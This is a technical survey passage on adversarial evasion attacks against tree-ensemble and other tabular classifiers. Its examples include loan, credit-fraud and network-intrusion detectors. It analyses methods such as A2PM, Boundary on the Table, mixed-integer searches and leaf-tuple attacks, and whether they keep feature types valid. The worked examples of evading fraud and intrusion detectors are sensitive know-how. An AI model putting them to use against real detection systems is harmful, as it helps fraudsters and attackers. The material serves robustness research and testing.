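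The adversarially trained network scored higher under attack than the undefended network did without an attack, on both LCLD (0.316 against 0.308) and IEEE-CIS (0.453 against 0.433). It may be a better model, or the training may have flattened the gradient that CAPGD follows, in which case the attack failed for much the same reason as on XGBoost. Running Square Attack on the retrained network would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports no such test.

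A check that rejected invalid rows would block about 97% of the Square Attack rows aimed at XGBoost on IEEE-CIS and 76% on LCLD. It would block none on CCFD, which has no rules to check. It would also reject the few genuine loans that fail the instalment formula, and it wouldn't stop an attack that produces valid rows, such as the search that fooled the Lending Club forest.

In their 2021 study, Simonetto and colleagues tried a stricter kind of rule as a defence. They gave the model extra 0/1 features, each computed from a pair of existing features and equal to 1 if exactly one of the two values is at or above its average. An attacker who moves only one value across its average must therefore change the extra feature too, so both changes appear in the model's input. This defence lowered the search's success rate on the Lending Club forest from 41.51% to 19.73%, but raised it slightly on a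 botnet dataset, from 5.41% to 6.63%. Retraining the Lending Club forest on valid adversarial examples instead lowered the rate to 3.90%, and combining the two defences lowered it to 0.77%.

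## Black-box searches built for mixed feature types

A type-aware search proposes only values that the feature types allow, whereas rounding, largest-column rules and validity filters deal with rows that an attack has already made invalid. Such a search suits tree ensembles because it can jump across a threshold without following a gradient. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision-based attack that works this way for most of its search. A2PM makes random moves within value ranges and category combinations that it learns from data, and it changed 89.2% of the labels on the four-feature CatBoost detector.

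### From the original row to the boundary

Unlike HopSkipJump, the attack in *Boundary on the Table* starts from the original row. It has four stages:

1. Ranking: it computes a SHAP value for each feature, which is the feature's share of the difference between this prediction and the average one.
2. Expansion: it repeatedly picks a feature at random, favouring those with large SHAP values, and proposes a new value. It widens the search until the label changes.
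3. Bisection: it runs a binary search between the last row with the original label and the first row with a new one.
4. Refinement: it moves one feature at a time back towards its original value and keeps the move if the label stays wrong.

In the expansion stage, a numeric feature $x_j$ gets a Gaussian step, and a projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the allowed range and, for an integer feature, to a whole number:

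$$x_j' = \Pi\big(x_j + s\,\Delta_j\big), \qquad \Delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_j^2)$$

A categorical feature jumps from its category $v$ to a category $v'$ with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(|\mathrm{SHAP}(v)| - |\mathrm{SHAP}(v')|\big)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

so categories with SHAP values of similar size replace each other most often. Every candidate in this stage is type-valid.

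In the expansion used by Kazoom and colleagues, SHAP values influence which feature moves, and a random draw determines where it goes. They call their approach "gradient-free direction estimation", but unlike HopSkipJump's average, the expansion doesn't compare labels to locate the boundary. The targeted version also favours changes that bring the row's SHAP values closer to the average for the target class. An earlier attack, MISLEAD (2024), had a similar design. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, it used SHAP values to choose the direction of the change and a binary search to find its size.

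### One move on a two-feature record

Suppose the loan model has only two trees. The tree for late payments still adds −0.6 below 2.5 and +0.4 otherwise, and a new tree for housing adds 0.35 for renting, 0.1 for free accommodation and −0.2 for owning. An applicant who has 3 late payments and rents scores 0.75, and the bank rejects positive scores. If the SHAP values are 0.6 for the late payments and 0.3 for renting, the attack picks late payments two times out of three.

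If the random step is −0.7, the number of late payments becomes 2.3, which the projection changes to 2. The score falls to −0.25 and the bank accepts. No valid row that fools the model is closer to the original.

If the attack picks housing instead, it needs a SHAP value for each category, say 0.3 for renting, −0.25 for owning and 0.05 for free accommodation. With $\sigma_j = 0.1$, the formula proposes owning 46% of the time, free accommodation 2% of the time and renting again 52% of the time. Proposing renting again wastes a query unless the code skips it. Renting and owning affect the score in opposite ways, but the formula compares absolute values, so it treats them as similar. That helps here because owning lowers the score the most. Even so, the bank still rejects an owner with 3 late payments at 0.2.

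The description includes no projection during bisection, so the search between 3 and 2 late payments tries 2.5, 2.25, 2.375 and so on. After ten halvings it reaches 2.499. Refinement then moves this value a tenth of the way back to 3, which gives 2.549, and the projection rounds it to 3. The bank rejects that, so the attack discards the move and keeps 2.499. The attack had already found a valid row with 2 late payments, but bisection replaced it with an off-type one.

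Kazoom and colleagues state that the result is always valid in range and type. The steps they describe ensure this only if the code also corrects the bisection points or falls back on the last valid row. With whole numbers, correcting the points can stall the search, because the midpoint of 2 and 3 rounds to 2 or 3. The search then also has to stop when no valid row lies between the two ends.

The published stopping rule has another problem on trees. Bisection ends when the two rows have nearly the same absolute SHAP values. In this example the SHAP value is 0.6 at 2.5 late payments and −0.4 just below that, so the gap between the absolute values stays at 0.2 however close the rows get.

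Readers can't determine what the code does from the paper's pseudocode. It omits the expansion, and its refinement loop moves the original row towards the adversarial one instead of the reverse.

### A SHAP value is not a slope

An appendix gives a simpler update for random forests, which moves the feature with the largest absolute SHAP value by a fixed step in the direction of that value's sign. Kazoom and colleagues present a proof that this is a valid replacement for a gradient, based on the claim that changing the feature with the largest SHAP value would affect the output most.

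The three-feature loan model is a counterexample. For the applicant with 3 late payments and an income of 30, both features raise the rejection score compared with the average applicant, so both have positive SHAP values. To get the loan, the applicant needs fewer late payments or a higher income. A rule that changes each feature in the direction of its SHAP sign would raise both, and the opposite rule would lower both, so either rule moves one feature the wrong way.

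The size of a SHAP value can mislead too. In that model, the SHAP value of 3 late payments equals the share of applicants who have fewer than 2.5. If that share is 10%, the SHAP value is only 0.1, even though one fewer late payment would lower the score by 1. SHAP values measure how unusual a feature's contribution is, which can help an attacker rank features but not choose which way to move them.

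Computing SHAP values also requires queries. An exact calculation for $d$ features compares the model's output over $2^d$ subsets, or 512 for nine features, and averages each over a set of background rows. Sampling uses fewer queries but is less accurate. A fast exact method exists for trees, but it needs access to the trees' structure, so the attack would no longer be black-box. Kazoom and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only labels, and they don't include the queries needed for SHAP values in their query bound.

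### Success rates on tree models

The experiments cover five small or medium-sized public datasets and eight models, four of them based on trees. Every attack used a step size of 0.1 and ran for at most 10 iterations. The table gives the targeted success rate, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

| Dataset | XGBoost | CatBoost | Random forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
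| Forest Cover Type | 96.4% (10) | 97.1% (10) | 96.9% (10) | 97.6% (10) |
| Credit Card Approval | 95.8% (10) | 96.1% (10) | 95.9% (10) | 95.7% (10) |
| Titanic | 100% (6.4) | 100% (6.9) | 100% (5.7) | 100% (6.3) |
| Balance-Scale | 100% (5.6) | 100% (7.2) | 100% (6.4) | 100% (3.3) |
| TicTacToe | 100% (7.3) | 100% (3.9) | 100% (3.6) | 100% (7.5) |

Tree models were about as vulnerable as the others. On Credit Card Approval, for example, the attack fooled logistic regression in 97.4% of cases and TabPFN, a pretrained neural network for tables, in 96.8%. Kazoom and colleagues also cite an earlier black-box attack that fooled a decision tree on this task only 32.4% of the time.

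The iteration counts are hard to interpret. An average of 10 is possible only if every row used all 10 iterations, yet the paper also describes the forest's success rate as climbing over those iterations. Iteration counts also aren't query counts. The paper says the attack needs few queries but gives no query counts, only a bound of order $\log(1/\tau)$ for bisection with tolerance $\tau$, plus $K \cdot d$ for refinement with up to $K$ moves per feature. The number of proposals the expansion may need is unbounded.

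The results also omit the size of the changes and the share of valid rows. Attacks reach a high success rate more easily without a limit on distance, as Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump did on German Credit.

On Balance-Scale, some of the attack's successes may be correct predictions rather than errors. The dataset has 625 rows, one for every combination of two weights and two distances from 1 to 5, and the label records which way the scale tips. If the attack makes the right-hand weight heavier, the scale may tip to the right, and a model that changes its prediction to match is correct. On TicTacToe, replacing an x with an o changes the difference between the players' counts by two, so the new board can't come from a real game, even though every square holds an allowed symbol.

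### How A2PM learns ranges and combinations

The adaptative perturbation pattern method (A2PM) keeps separate records for each class, so a modified attack flow takes its values from other flows of the same kind of attack. *Adaptative Perturbation Patterns* defines two kinds of pattern.

An interval pattern handles numeric features. It records the smallest value $m$ and largest value $M$ in the class and changes a feature by

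$$(M - m)\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a random number, by default between 0.1 and 0.3. The pattern adds or subtracts this amount at random and cuts off the result at $m$ or $M$. If the value is already at one end, the pattern moves it inwards. The user can restrict chosen features to whole-number steps.

A combination pattern handles categorical features. It records every combination of values that occurs in the class and replaces the row's combination with another one from the record. If some columns are locked, the pattern picks only combinations that match their current values. Because the pattern copies all the columns together from real rows, one-hot groups stay valid without a list of the groups.

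Patterns run in sequence, each building on the previous result. In the paper's example, one pattern changes a category, another finds values of two other features that fit the new category, and an interval pattern then shifts one of those two features. This last step can undo the fit because the interval covers the whole class, not just the rows with the new category.

Suppose rejected applicants have between 0 and 10 late payments. For the applicant who rents and has 3 late payments, the step is then 1, 2 or 3. If it is 2, the applicant moves to 1 or 5 late payments with equal probability. The combination pattern might then change renting to owning. The bank accepts an owner with 1 late payment and rejects one with 5. With the probabilities from the paper's experiments, 0.6 for changing each numeric feature and 0.4 for the combination, the row doesn't change in 24% of attempts.

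A2PM uses the model's predictions to decide which rows to keep perturbing and when to stop. Failed attempts don't affect the direction of the next perturbation.

The minimum step can make the search miss nearby solutions. If one rejected applicant had 40 late payments, the smallest step would be 4, so the applicant in the example could only move to 0 or to 7 and above, and no single move could reach the solution at 2. This problem is worst in columns with a few extreme values, such as byte counts.

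A2PM can also learn from data in batches, in which case it replaces the recorded limits with running averages. If the smallest count is 0 in one batch and 1 in the next, averaging them with equal weights gives a lower limit of 0.5. A count clipped to that limit would not be a whole number unless the code rounds it afterwards.

### A2PM against random forests

A2PM's designers tested it on two sets of network traffic. CIC-IDS2017, from an office network, had 58 numeric and 25 categorical columns after encoding. IoT-23, from networks of wirelessly connected Internet of Things devices, had 8 numeric and 34 categorical columns. The forests had 100 trees with a maximum depth of 32, and the attacks ran only on malicious flows, for up to 50 iterations.

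On CIC-IDS2017, the forest detected over 99% of malicious flows before the attack. One iteration of the targeted attack lowered this by about 33 percentage points, compared with 15 for a neural network. By the end of the attack, both models had very low accuracy. On IoT-23, the forest levelled off at about 86%, while the neural network fell below 50% after 43 iterations.

The designers suggest that tree models may be inherently more robust on IoT traffic. Alternatively, A2PM may have run out of new rows to try. It had only 8 numeric features to vary there, and it locked the port, protocol and service columns, which left few combinations.

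Adding one A2PM example per malicious flow to the training data kept the CIC-IDS2017 forest's accuracy at 99.91% through all 50 iterations of the targeted attack. But A2PM generated both the training examples and the attack, so the result shows that the forest had learned to recognise A2PM's perturbations, and another search method could still evade it.

A2PM's designers also compared one modified flow from each dataset with the output of two image attacks, JSMA and OnePixel. JSMA assigned one flow to ports 80 and 88 at once, and another to both TCP and ICMP. A2PM avoided such contradictions. On IoT-23, it replaced the connection state and history with a pair already found in other flows of the same attack.

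A2PM's numeric changes on CIC-IDS2017 are less convincing. The original flow lasted 109 seconds at 0.0825 packets per second, which makes 9 packets, and its average gap of 13.6 seconds implies the same number. A2PM changed the duration to 119 seconds, the rate to 0.0429 packets per second and the average gap to 19.4 seconds. The new rate implies 5.1 packets, while the new gap implies 7.1. No flow can have those three values together, although the paper describes this one as valid traffic that a network could carry. The interval pattern treats each column separately, and the paper leaves a new pattern for correlated numeric features to future work.

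### Inputs, queries and failed searches

| | *Boundary on the Table* | A2PM |
|---|---|---|
| What the user declares | Types, ranges, categories and any other rules | Numeric, integer, categorical and locked columns |
| Data | Background rows for SHAP, and rows of the target class for a targeted attack | Labelled rows of every class under attack |
| Queries per row | SHAP, expansion, bisection and refinement, with no total reported | One per iteration, so about 50 at most in the original experiments |
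| Off-type candidates | During bisection, and possibly in the result | None if the declarations are right and the limits are fixed |

A2PM needs fewer queries but relies more on its data. CIC-IDS2017 contains only 11 flows of the Heartbleed attack, and the designers used 30% of the data for the attacks, so A2PM learned the ranges and combinations for Heartbleed from about three flows. A2PM also relies on the user to declare which columns hold integers. The example configuration on the package's page, PyPI's *Adaptative Perturbation Pattern Method*, lists these columns, and a count that the user forgets to list can become a fraction.

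Neither search proves anything when it fails. Suppose each random move by A2PM has a probability $p$ of fooling the model. The chance that $n$ independent moves all fail is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, a row survives 50 moves 36% of the time. Later studies allowed fewer moves, 30 in *Towards Adversarial Realism and Robust Learning for IoT Intrusion Detection and Classification* (2023) and 15 in *An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024). The same row would survive 30 moves 55% of the time and 15 moves 74% of the time, so a model looks more robust only because the attack stops earlier.

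A2PM may stop even sooner, because it ends the attack when recent iterations have fooled the model on no further rows. In a batch of thousands, some row nearly always succeeds and keeps the attack running, but a row attacked alone has no others to prolong it. The example on PyPI sets a "patience" of 2, which presumably means that the attack ends after two iterations without a new success.

On a small table, the attacker can replace the random search with a complete one. Scoring all 625 possible rows of Balance-Scale shows exactly which valid changes alter each prediction. If no valid change within the allowed distance alters a prediction, the search proves that the prediction is robust within that distance. Larger tables have far too many possible rows to score, so a proof requires a method that uses the trees' thresholds.

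### Type checks in other gradient-free attacks

Most attacks on tabular data now include some kind of validity rule. Dyrmishi and colleagues searched the literature in February and March 2025 and found 61 attacks in 53 studies. They count 23 of these attacks as gradient-free, although their table lists 21. Structural constraints, which cover types, ranges and encodings, appear in 38 of the 53 studies. Limits on which features can change appear in 33, and constraints on how features relate to each other appear in 28. Only 13 studies include all three kinds of constraint.

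The review does not separately count the gradient-free attacks that check feature types. It classes nearly every study behind those attacks as considering feasibility, but that label covers much more than types. For example, the label includes a study of genetic and particle-swarm searches that left some features unchanged but, according to the review, overlooked domain constraints. The type checks the review describes most explicitly are those that Cartella and colleagues added to ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump.

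Dyrmishi and colleagues find that researchers have adapted few gradient-free image attacks to tabular data, and that it is unclear what makes such an attack work under realistic constraints. Only 18 studies address efficiency, and they measure it in different ways, usually by running time. The number of queries would be a more informative measure for attacks on a system that limits or monitors queries. Few results are directly comparable, because about half of the 61 datasets appear in only one study and only 21 attacks have public code.

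Researchers also disagree about whether the true label has to stay the same, which was the difficulty with Balance-Scale. Only 6 of the 53 studies in the review explicitly consider it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), also in the review, argue that the label can change as long as the attacker gets what they want with a feasible row. That makes sense for a fraudster who only needs a payment to go through, but a tester who ignores the true label can't tell whether the model made a mistake.

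## Searching leaves and thresholds instead of following a gradient

Black-box searches find thresholds by trial and error. An attacker who has the model file can search the cells directly, because there are finitely many. Several attacks do this, so they need neither a gradient nor a smoothed copy of the trees. On models of moderate size, they can also prove that no closer adversarial example exists. But most of them put the changed value right beside a threshold, so a changed count is nearly always an invalid value that isn't a whole number.

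### The trees as a mixed-integer program

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) formulates the search for the closest adversarial example as a mixed-integer linear program. Solving such a program means finding the values of variables that minimise a weighted sum, subject to linear equations and inequalities, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues used Gurobi, a general-purpose solver for these programs.

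The whole-number variables don't stand for features. Each is 0 or 1 and records the answer to one comparison in the trees. In the loan model, $p_a$ is 1 if late payments are below 2.5, $p_b$ is 1 if income is below 32, and $p_g$ is 1 if the guarantor value is below 0.5. Answers about the same feature have to agree with each other, since a value below 2.5 is also below 6.5. For a feature with thresholds sorted from lowest to highest, the program therefore requires

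$$p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_K$$

A second set of variables has one entry per leaf, which is 1 if the row reaches that leaf and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tree first asks whether late payments are below 2.5 and, only if they are, whether income is below 32. It has leaves $l_1$ and $l_2$ for low and high income, and $l_3$ for everyone with more late payments. The constraints are

$$l_1 + l_2 + l_3 = 1, \qquad l_1 + l_2 = p_a = 1 - l_3, \qquad l_1 \le p_b \le 1 - l_2$$

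With 3 late payments, $p_a$ is 0, which forces $l_3$ to 1 and both $l_1$ and $l_2$ to 0. The last constraint then allows either value of $p_b$, because the row never reaches the income comparison. With 2 late payments, $l_3$ is 0 and the income comparison determines which of $l_1$ and $l_2$ is 1.

The model's output is the sum of the leaf variables multiplied by their leaf values. That is a linear expression, so requiring a different prediction takes one more inequality. Each tree in the loan model has a single comparison, so the leaf variables drop out and the bank accepts if

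$$-0.3 - p_a + 0.6\,p_b + 0.6\,p_g \le 0$$

That leaves the distance. The cheapest change to a feature depends only on which interval between thresholds the new value falls in. It is zero if the value stays in its interval, and otherwise the distance to the near end of the new one. A weighted sum of the $p$ variables can reproduce these costs for L1, squared L2, and L0, which counts the changed features. L-infinity needs one extra variable for the largest change. For the applicant (3, 30, 0), the squared L2 distance is

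$$0.25\,p_a + 4\,(1 - p_b) + 0.25\,(1 - p_g)$$

The closest solution sets $p_a$ to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, at a distance of 0.5. A value of exactly 2.5 would still count as too many late payments, so the program subtracts a guard value of 0.0001 and returns 2.4999. This is the true minimum in continuous space, but it is off-type because the number of late payments must be an integer.

### Why no fast exact method is likely

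Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the core of the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists think none exists.

The proof translates a standard logic puzzle (3-SAT) into trees. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", that must all hold at once. A feature above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes one tree, which returns 1 if the clause holds and minus the total number of clauses if it doesn't. With 13 clauses, a full solution scores 13, and breaking even one clause lowers the score to at most 12 − 13 = −1. A method that could always find a row with a positive score quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

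Every threshold in this construction is 0.5, so the proof still works if all the features are Boolean. Requiring valid values therefore doesn't make the problem easy in general. Attackers usually have a misclassified row to start from, but that doesn't help much either. Adding one tree that returns a large positive number beyond some distant threshold would supply such a row without making nearer misclassified rows any easier to find.

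Some special cases are fast to solve. Zhang and colleagues mention a single tree, and boosted trees with only one comparison each, like those in the loan model. With such boosted trees and an L-infinity budget, each feature can take its worst value independently of the others, so the attacker adds up the worst cases.

### Exact output changes across a threshold

Solving the program can take a long time, so Kantchelian and colleagues also designed a fast approximate attack. It uses symbolic prediction to calculate what a finite difference is meant to measure.

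The method finds the leaves a row can reach in each tree when at most one feature changes. At each comparison, it follows every branch that stays within this limit and drops any that would require changing a second feature. At each leaf, it records the changed feature, the interval of values that leads there, and the difference between that leaf's value and the value of the leaf the original row reaches. Adding these differences across the trees for each feature and interval gives the exact effect of every possible single-feature change.

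For the loan applicant, the full list is:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Late payments below 2.5 | −1.0 |
| Income of 32 or more | −0.6 |
| Guarantor value of 0.5 or more | −0.6 |

ZOO's estimate for the same applicant was 0 for all three. Symbolic prediction needs no step length because the trees contain the positions of the jumps. It also returns an interval instead of a point, so the attacker can pick 2 late payments.

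The attack makes the single best change, updates the list and repeats until the prediction flips. This is meant to change few features, regardless of how much each one changes. The attack can stall when the score improves only if two features change together.

Kantchelian and colleagues call their method's speedup exponential compared with scoring each candidate separately. In practice, it divides the running time by roughly the number of trees. For 1,000 trees with 15 comparisons each, their formulas give about 280 times fewer steps, ignoring constants.

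### Exact distances on handwritten digits

They tested both methods on images of the digits 2 and 6 from the MNIST collection, with 784 pixels scaled to between 0 and 1. The two tree ensembles were a boosted model with 1,000 trees of depth 4 and a random forest of 80 trees, and each misclassified at most 0.25% of the test images. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, smaller changes were enough to make the tree ensembles misclassify than the other five models, under all four distances.

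The comparison with the neural network is slightly unfair to the trees, because the solver found the exact minimum distance for the trees, while gradient descent may have missed closer examples for the network. But the distances for the linear models and a model built from linear pieces were also exact, and the trees did worse than those models too.

Kantchelian and colleagues then added examples from the fast attack to the training data at every boosting round, more than 11 million in total. Fooling the resulting model required changing more pixels than for any other model, but the changes were smaller than for the original boosted model under L1, L2 and L-infinity. The solver had not finished after a day on a six-core computer, so they gave it the fast attack's solution as a starting point and stopped it after an hour. The distances for this model are therefore upper limits on the true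 minimum.

### Moving one leaf at a time

The leaf-tuple attack of Zhang and colleagues is faster but gives up the guarantee. A leaf tuple lists one leaf from each tree, and it is valid if the leaves' boxes overlap. The overlap is a cell, and the point in it closest to the original row is easy to calculate.

The attack starts from a misclassified row. At each step it considers the valid leaf tuples that differ from the current one in a single leaf, keeps those that the model still misclassifies, and moves to the one closest to the original row. It only has to consider changes in trees whose leaf boundaries keep the current point from moving closer to the original row. It scores each neighbouring tuple by subtracting the old leaf's value from the current score and adding the new leaf's value.

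The attack can start from the accepted applicant (0, 40, 1). The point in that applicant's cell nearest to the rejected applicant is 2.12 away. Switching the income leaf reduces the distance to 0.71, and switching the guarantor leaf then reduces it to 0.5. The only remaining switch leads to a rejection, so the attack stops at the threshold of 2.5 late payments.

This search gets stuck if it starts from the accepted applicant at (3, 40, 1), the same starting case that could trap HopSkipJump. That applicant's cell is 2.06 away. Changing the income or guarantor leaf causes a rejection, and changing the late-payments leaf increases the distance to 2.12. The best solution requires all three changes. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by starting from 20 random rows and adding random noise when the search stops. The mixed-integer program avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a starting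 row.

Changing one feature at a time instead of one leaf at a time more than doubled the average L2 distance on MNIST, from 0.108 to 0.229, because reaching a new leaf often requires changing several features together.

### Distances and running times

Zhang and colleagues used ten datasets, all scaled to between 0 and 1. Nine had ordinary XGBoost models. The table gives the average L-infinity distance and the time per row for those nine.

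| Dataset | Exact program | Leaf-tuple attack | HopSkipJump | Time, exact program | Time, leaf-tuple attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.256 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.078 | 0.084 s | 0.002 s |
| MNIST, 2 and 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.277 | 28.7 s | 0.222 s |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 6.6 s | 0.007 s |
| MNIST | 0.014 | 0.029 | 0.117 | 375 s | 0.237 s |
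| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 0.065 | 15 min | 0.370 s |
| webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 27.5 s | 0.051 s |
| covtype | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.074 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 52 min | 0.036 s |

The leaf-tuple attack found distances at most 2.15 times the minimum, and on HIGGS it ran about 87,000 times faster than the exact program. On random forests, its L2 distances were within 7% of the minimum for nine of the ten datasets. The tenth, Bosch, had only a model trained to resist attacks. On that model, the attack found an average distance of 0.143, compared with 0.100 for the exact program.

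HopSkipJump always found valid adversarial examples, but they were farther away than necessary, up to 29 times the minimum distance on webspam. An evaluation that relied on it would have made the webspam model look much more robust than it is. HopSkipJump has a harder task because it uses only the model's predicted labels. Cube, a random search similar to Square Attack, also treats the model as a black box, but it came closer to the minimum than HopSkipJump on the seven larger datasets.

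### Reusing the features that earlier attacks changed

These methods start from scratch for each row, even when an evaluation attacks thousands of rows on the same model. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* that adversarial examples for a model tend to change the same few features. In 10,000 adversarial examples for each of two datasets, fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

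One method attacks a few hundred rows, records which features change, and fixes all the others at their original values. Each comparison on a fixed feature then has a known result, so the method deletes it from the trees, along with the branch that the row can't reach. Any adversarial example for the smaller trees also works against the full model. If the smaller trees have no adversarial example, the full model might still have one, so a second version of the method then runs the original search.

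They tested this with the mixed-integer program and with Veritas, a heuristic search that picks compatible leaves to push the model's score as far as possible within a fixed budget. Across ten datasets and three kinds of tree ensemble, the reduced search was 9 times faster on average and succeeded on 90% of the rows that had a solution. With the second search as a backup, it was 4 times faster on average and lost no solutions.

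Deleting fixed comparisons would also be a clean way to keep the search from changing fields that an attacker can't edit, such as date of birth, because no remaining tree would test them. One-hot groups need more care, because if the reduced search may change only one column of a group, any change leaves either two columns active or none.

Cascioli and colleagues treat all inputs as real numbers and measure only L-infinity distances. They found no consistent speedup on datasets with fewer than 25 features or with only categorical features. They note that L-infinity distance isn't meaningful for categorical features.

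### A threshold plus an offset

The type problem is easiest to see in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's attack on a single scikit-learn decision tree. The attack starts at the row's current leaf, moves up the tree to look for a nearby leaf with a different label, and changes the features that keep the row from reaching that leaf. It sets each of these features to the split threshold plus or minus an offset, which is 0.001 by default. Besides the offset, the attack's only arguments are the model and a switch for progress bars, so the user can't declare feature types.

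In an example from the toolbox's notebook, *ART decision tree classifier attack*, the attack changes [4, 4, 1, 1] to [4, 1.9, 0.9, 1]. The thresholds are 2 and 1, and the offset is 0.1, so two of the four whole numbers become fractions. The default offset would have given 1.999 and 0.999.

An offset of 0.5 would fix some of these cases. A threshold of 2.5 would then give 2 or 3 late payments, and a Boolean column with a threshold of 0.5 would get 0 or 1. But a threshold of 2 would give 1.5 or 2.5. The attack applies the same offset to every feature, so no single setting works for a tree with both whole-number and half-integer thresholds. According to the notebook, a large offset can also take a feature outside its normal range. Its example uses an offset of 20 on images whose pixels run from 0 to 16.

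### Restricting the search to allowed values

Kantchelian and colleagues' treatment of Boolean features extends to whole-number features, for which they give no general rule. They point out that all thresholds between 0 and 1 split a Boolean feature's values the same way, so one variable can represent them all. The same is true of any two thresholds with no allowed value between them.

For an integer feature under the strict rule, the interval from $\tau_i$ up to, but not including, $\tau_{i+1}$ contains the whole numbers

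$$\lceil \tau_i \rceil,\ \dots,\ \lceil \tau_{i+1} \rceil - 1$$

where $\lceil \cdot \rceil$ rounds up. If the first number is greater than the last, the interval is empty, and the program can exclude it by adding $p_i = p_{i+1}$. For every other interval, the cost becomes the distance to the nearest whole number inside it instead of the distance to its edge. The program stays linear and gets no larger, because it already has a separate cost for each interval.

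In the loan model, the squared distance changes to

$$p_a + 4\,(1 - p_b) + (1 - p_g)$$

Income keeps its old cost because it is a real number. The cheapest solution still sets $p_a$ to 1, which now means 2 late payments at a distance of 1. The effect is larger in the two other versions of the model:

| Thresholds on late payments | Exact search without types | Exact search with types |
|---|---|---|
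| 2.5 | 2.4999 late payments, distance 0.5 | 2 late payments, distance 1 |
| 3 | 2.9999 late payments, distance 0.0001 | 2 late payments, distance 1 |
| 2.5 and 3 | 2.9999 late payments, distance 0.0001 | 2 late payments and a guarantor, distance 1.41 |

In the last version, the search without types reports an applicant who is practically on the decision boundary. With types, the search excludes the interval from 2.5 to 3 and must also change the guarantor value. An exact distance computed without types is still a valid lower bound, but it can be too low by a factor of 10,000.

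The leaf-tuple attack needs the same change, so that it keeps only boxes containing an allowed value for every feature and measures the distance to the nearest allowed row. In Zhang and colleagues' boxes, each feature's interval excludes its lower end $l$ and includes its upper end $r$, so the whole numbers in it run from $\lfloor l \rfloor + 1$ to $\lfloor r \rfloor$, where $\lfloor \cdot \rfloor$ rounds down.

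A strict filter can block the search, though. In the last version of the loan model, going from 3 to 2 late payments crosses two thresholds, 2.5 and 3, in two different trees. Changing one leaf at a time would lead into the interval between them, which the filter has removed because it contains no whole number, so the attack has to change both leaves in one move. Zhang and colleagues already allow this when several trees share exactly the same threshold, and thresholds of 2.5 and 3 split whole numbers in the same way.

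There is a simpler repair for tools that the user can't modify. Before the attack, replace every threshold $\tau$ on an integer feature by

$$\lceil \tau \rceil - 0.5$$

under the strict rule, or $\lfloor \tau \rfloor + 0.5$ under the ≤ rule. Predictions for valid rows don't change, but every cell now contains a whole number, and rounding a value from just beyond a threshold never takes it back across. The tool would still count the step from 3 to 2 late payments as 0.5, so the row it returns may not be the closest valid one.

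### One-hot groups and relations between columns

For one-hot groups, Kantchelian and colleagues do give a constraint. If $p_i$ is 1 when column $i$ is below 0.5, then a group of $K$ columns must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i = K - 1$$

so exactly one column is above 0.5. The costs need correcting here as well, because a program that measures to the thresholds would count a switch of category as an L2 distance of 0.71 instead of 1.41.

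Checking each column separately isn't enough for the leaf-tuple attack, because a box that requires two columns of a group to be above 0.5 contains an allowed value for each column but no allowed category. Checking pairs of leaves isn't enough either. If three leaves from different trees each rule out a different one of three categories, any two of them leave one category possible, but all three leave none. Ordinary boxes don't have this problem, because if every pair overlaps, all of them share a common point. Methods that only compare leaves in pairs would need an additional check for each group.

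Relations between columns require actual feature values, which the $p$ variables don't contain. The program can then declare an integer variable $z$ for late payments and link it to the comparison at 2.5:

$$z \le 2 + M(1 - p_a), \qquad z \ge 3 - M p_a$$

where $M$ is a number larger than any possible count. If $p_a$ is 1, the first inequality limits $z$ to 2, and if $p_a$ is 0, the second requires at least 3. With such variables, a rule that total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt is one more linear equation. The instalment formula for Lending Club loans is linear only if the interest rate and term stay fixed. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately avoided constants like $M$, which can slow a solver down, so it makes sense to add these variables only for columns that appear in a relation.

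### What the published tools and results include

Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees* reproduces the documentation of RobustTrees, a public version of the mixed-integer attack for XGBoost. RobustTrees has options for the guard value and the number of digits used to round thresholds, but none for feature types. According to the documentation, the attack stops so close to a threshold that XGBoost's own prediction function sometimes doesn't register the crossing, so the developers wrote a separate function that reads a text copy of the trees. An example that succeeds under that function may not fool the deployed model. Whole-number values would usually avoid this problem, because they tend to lie well away from the thresholds.

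*Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Vos and Verwer, 2020) presents GROOT, a training method that gives the user more control over individual features. The user can fix a feature, let it move in only one direction, or limit how far it moves in each direction. GROOT also handles categorical columns directly. It has no setting for whole numbers, so a count that may move by 1 can still become a fraction such as 2.4 in the attacks it trains against.

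| Work | Type rules it describes | Data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Boolean columns and one-hot groups | Pixels scaled to 0–1 |
| RobustTrees | None among its options | Columns scaled to 0–1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Ten datasets scaled to 0–1 |
| Cascioli and colleagues | None | Ten datasets, images and tables |
| Single-tree attack in the toolbox | None among its arguments | Digit images in the notebook |

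Zhang and colleagues also mention a 2020 integer program that accepts only binary inputs and runs about four times faster than the general one. If every feature is Boolean, that restriction is enough to keep the types valid.

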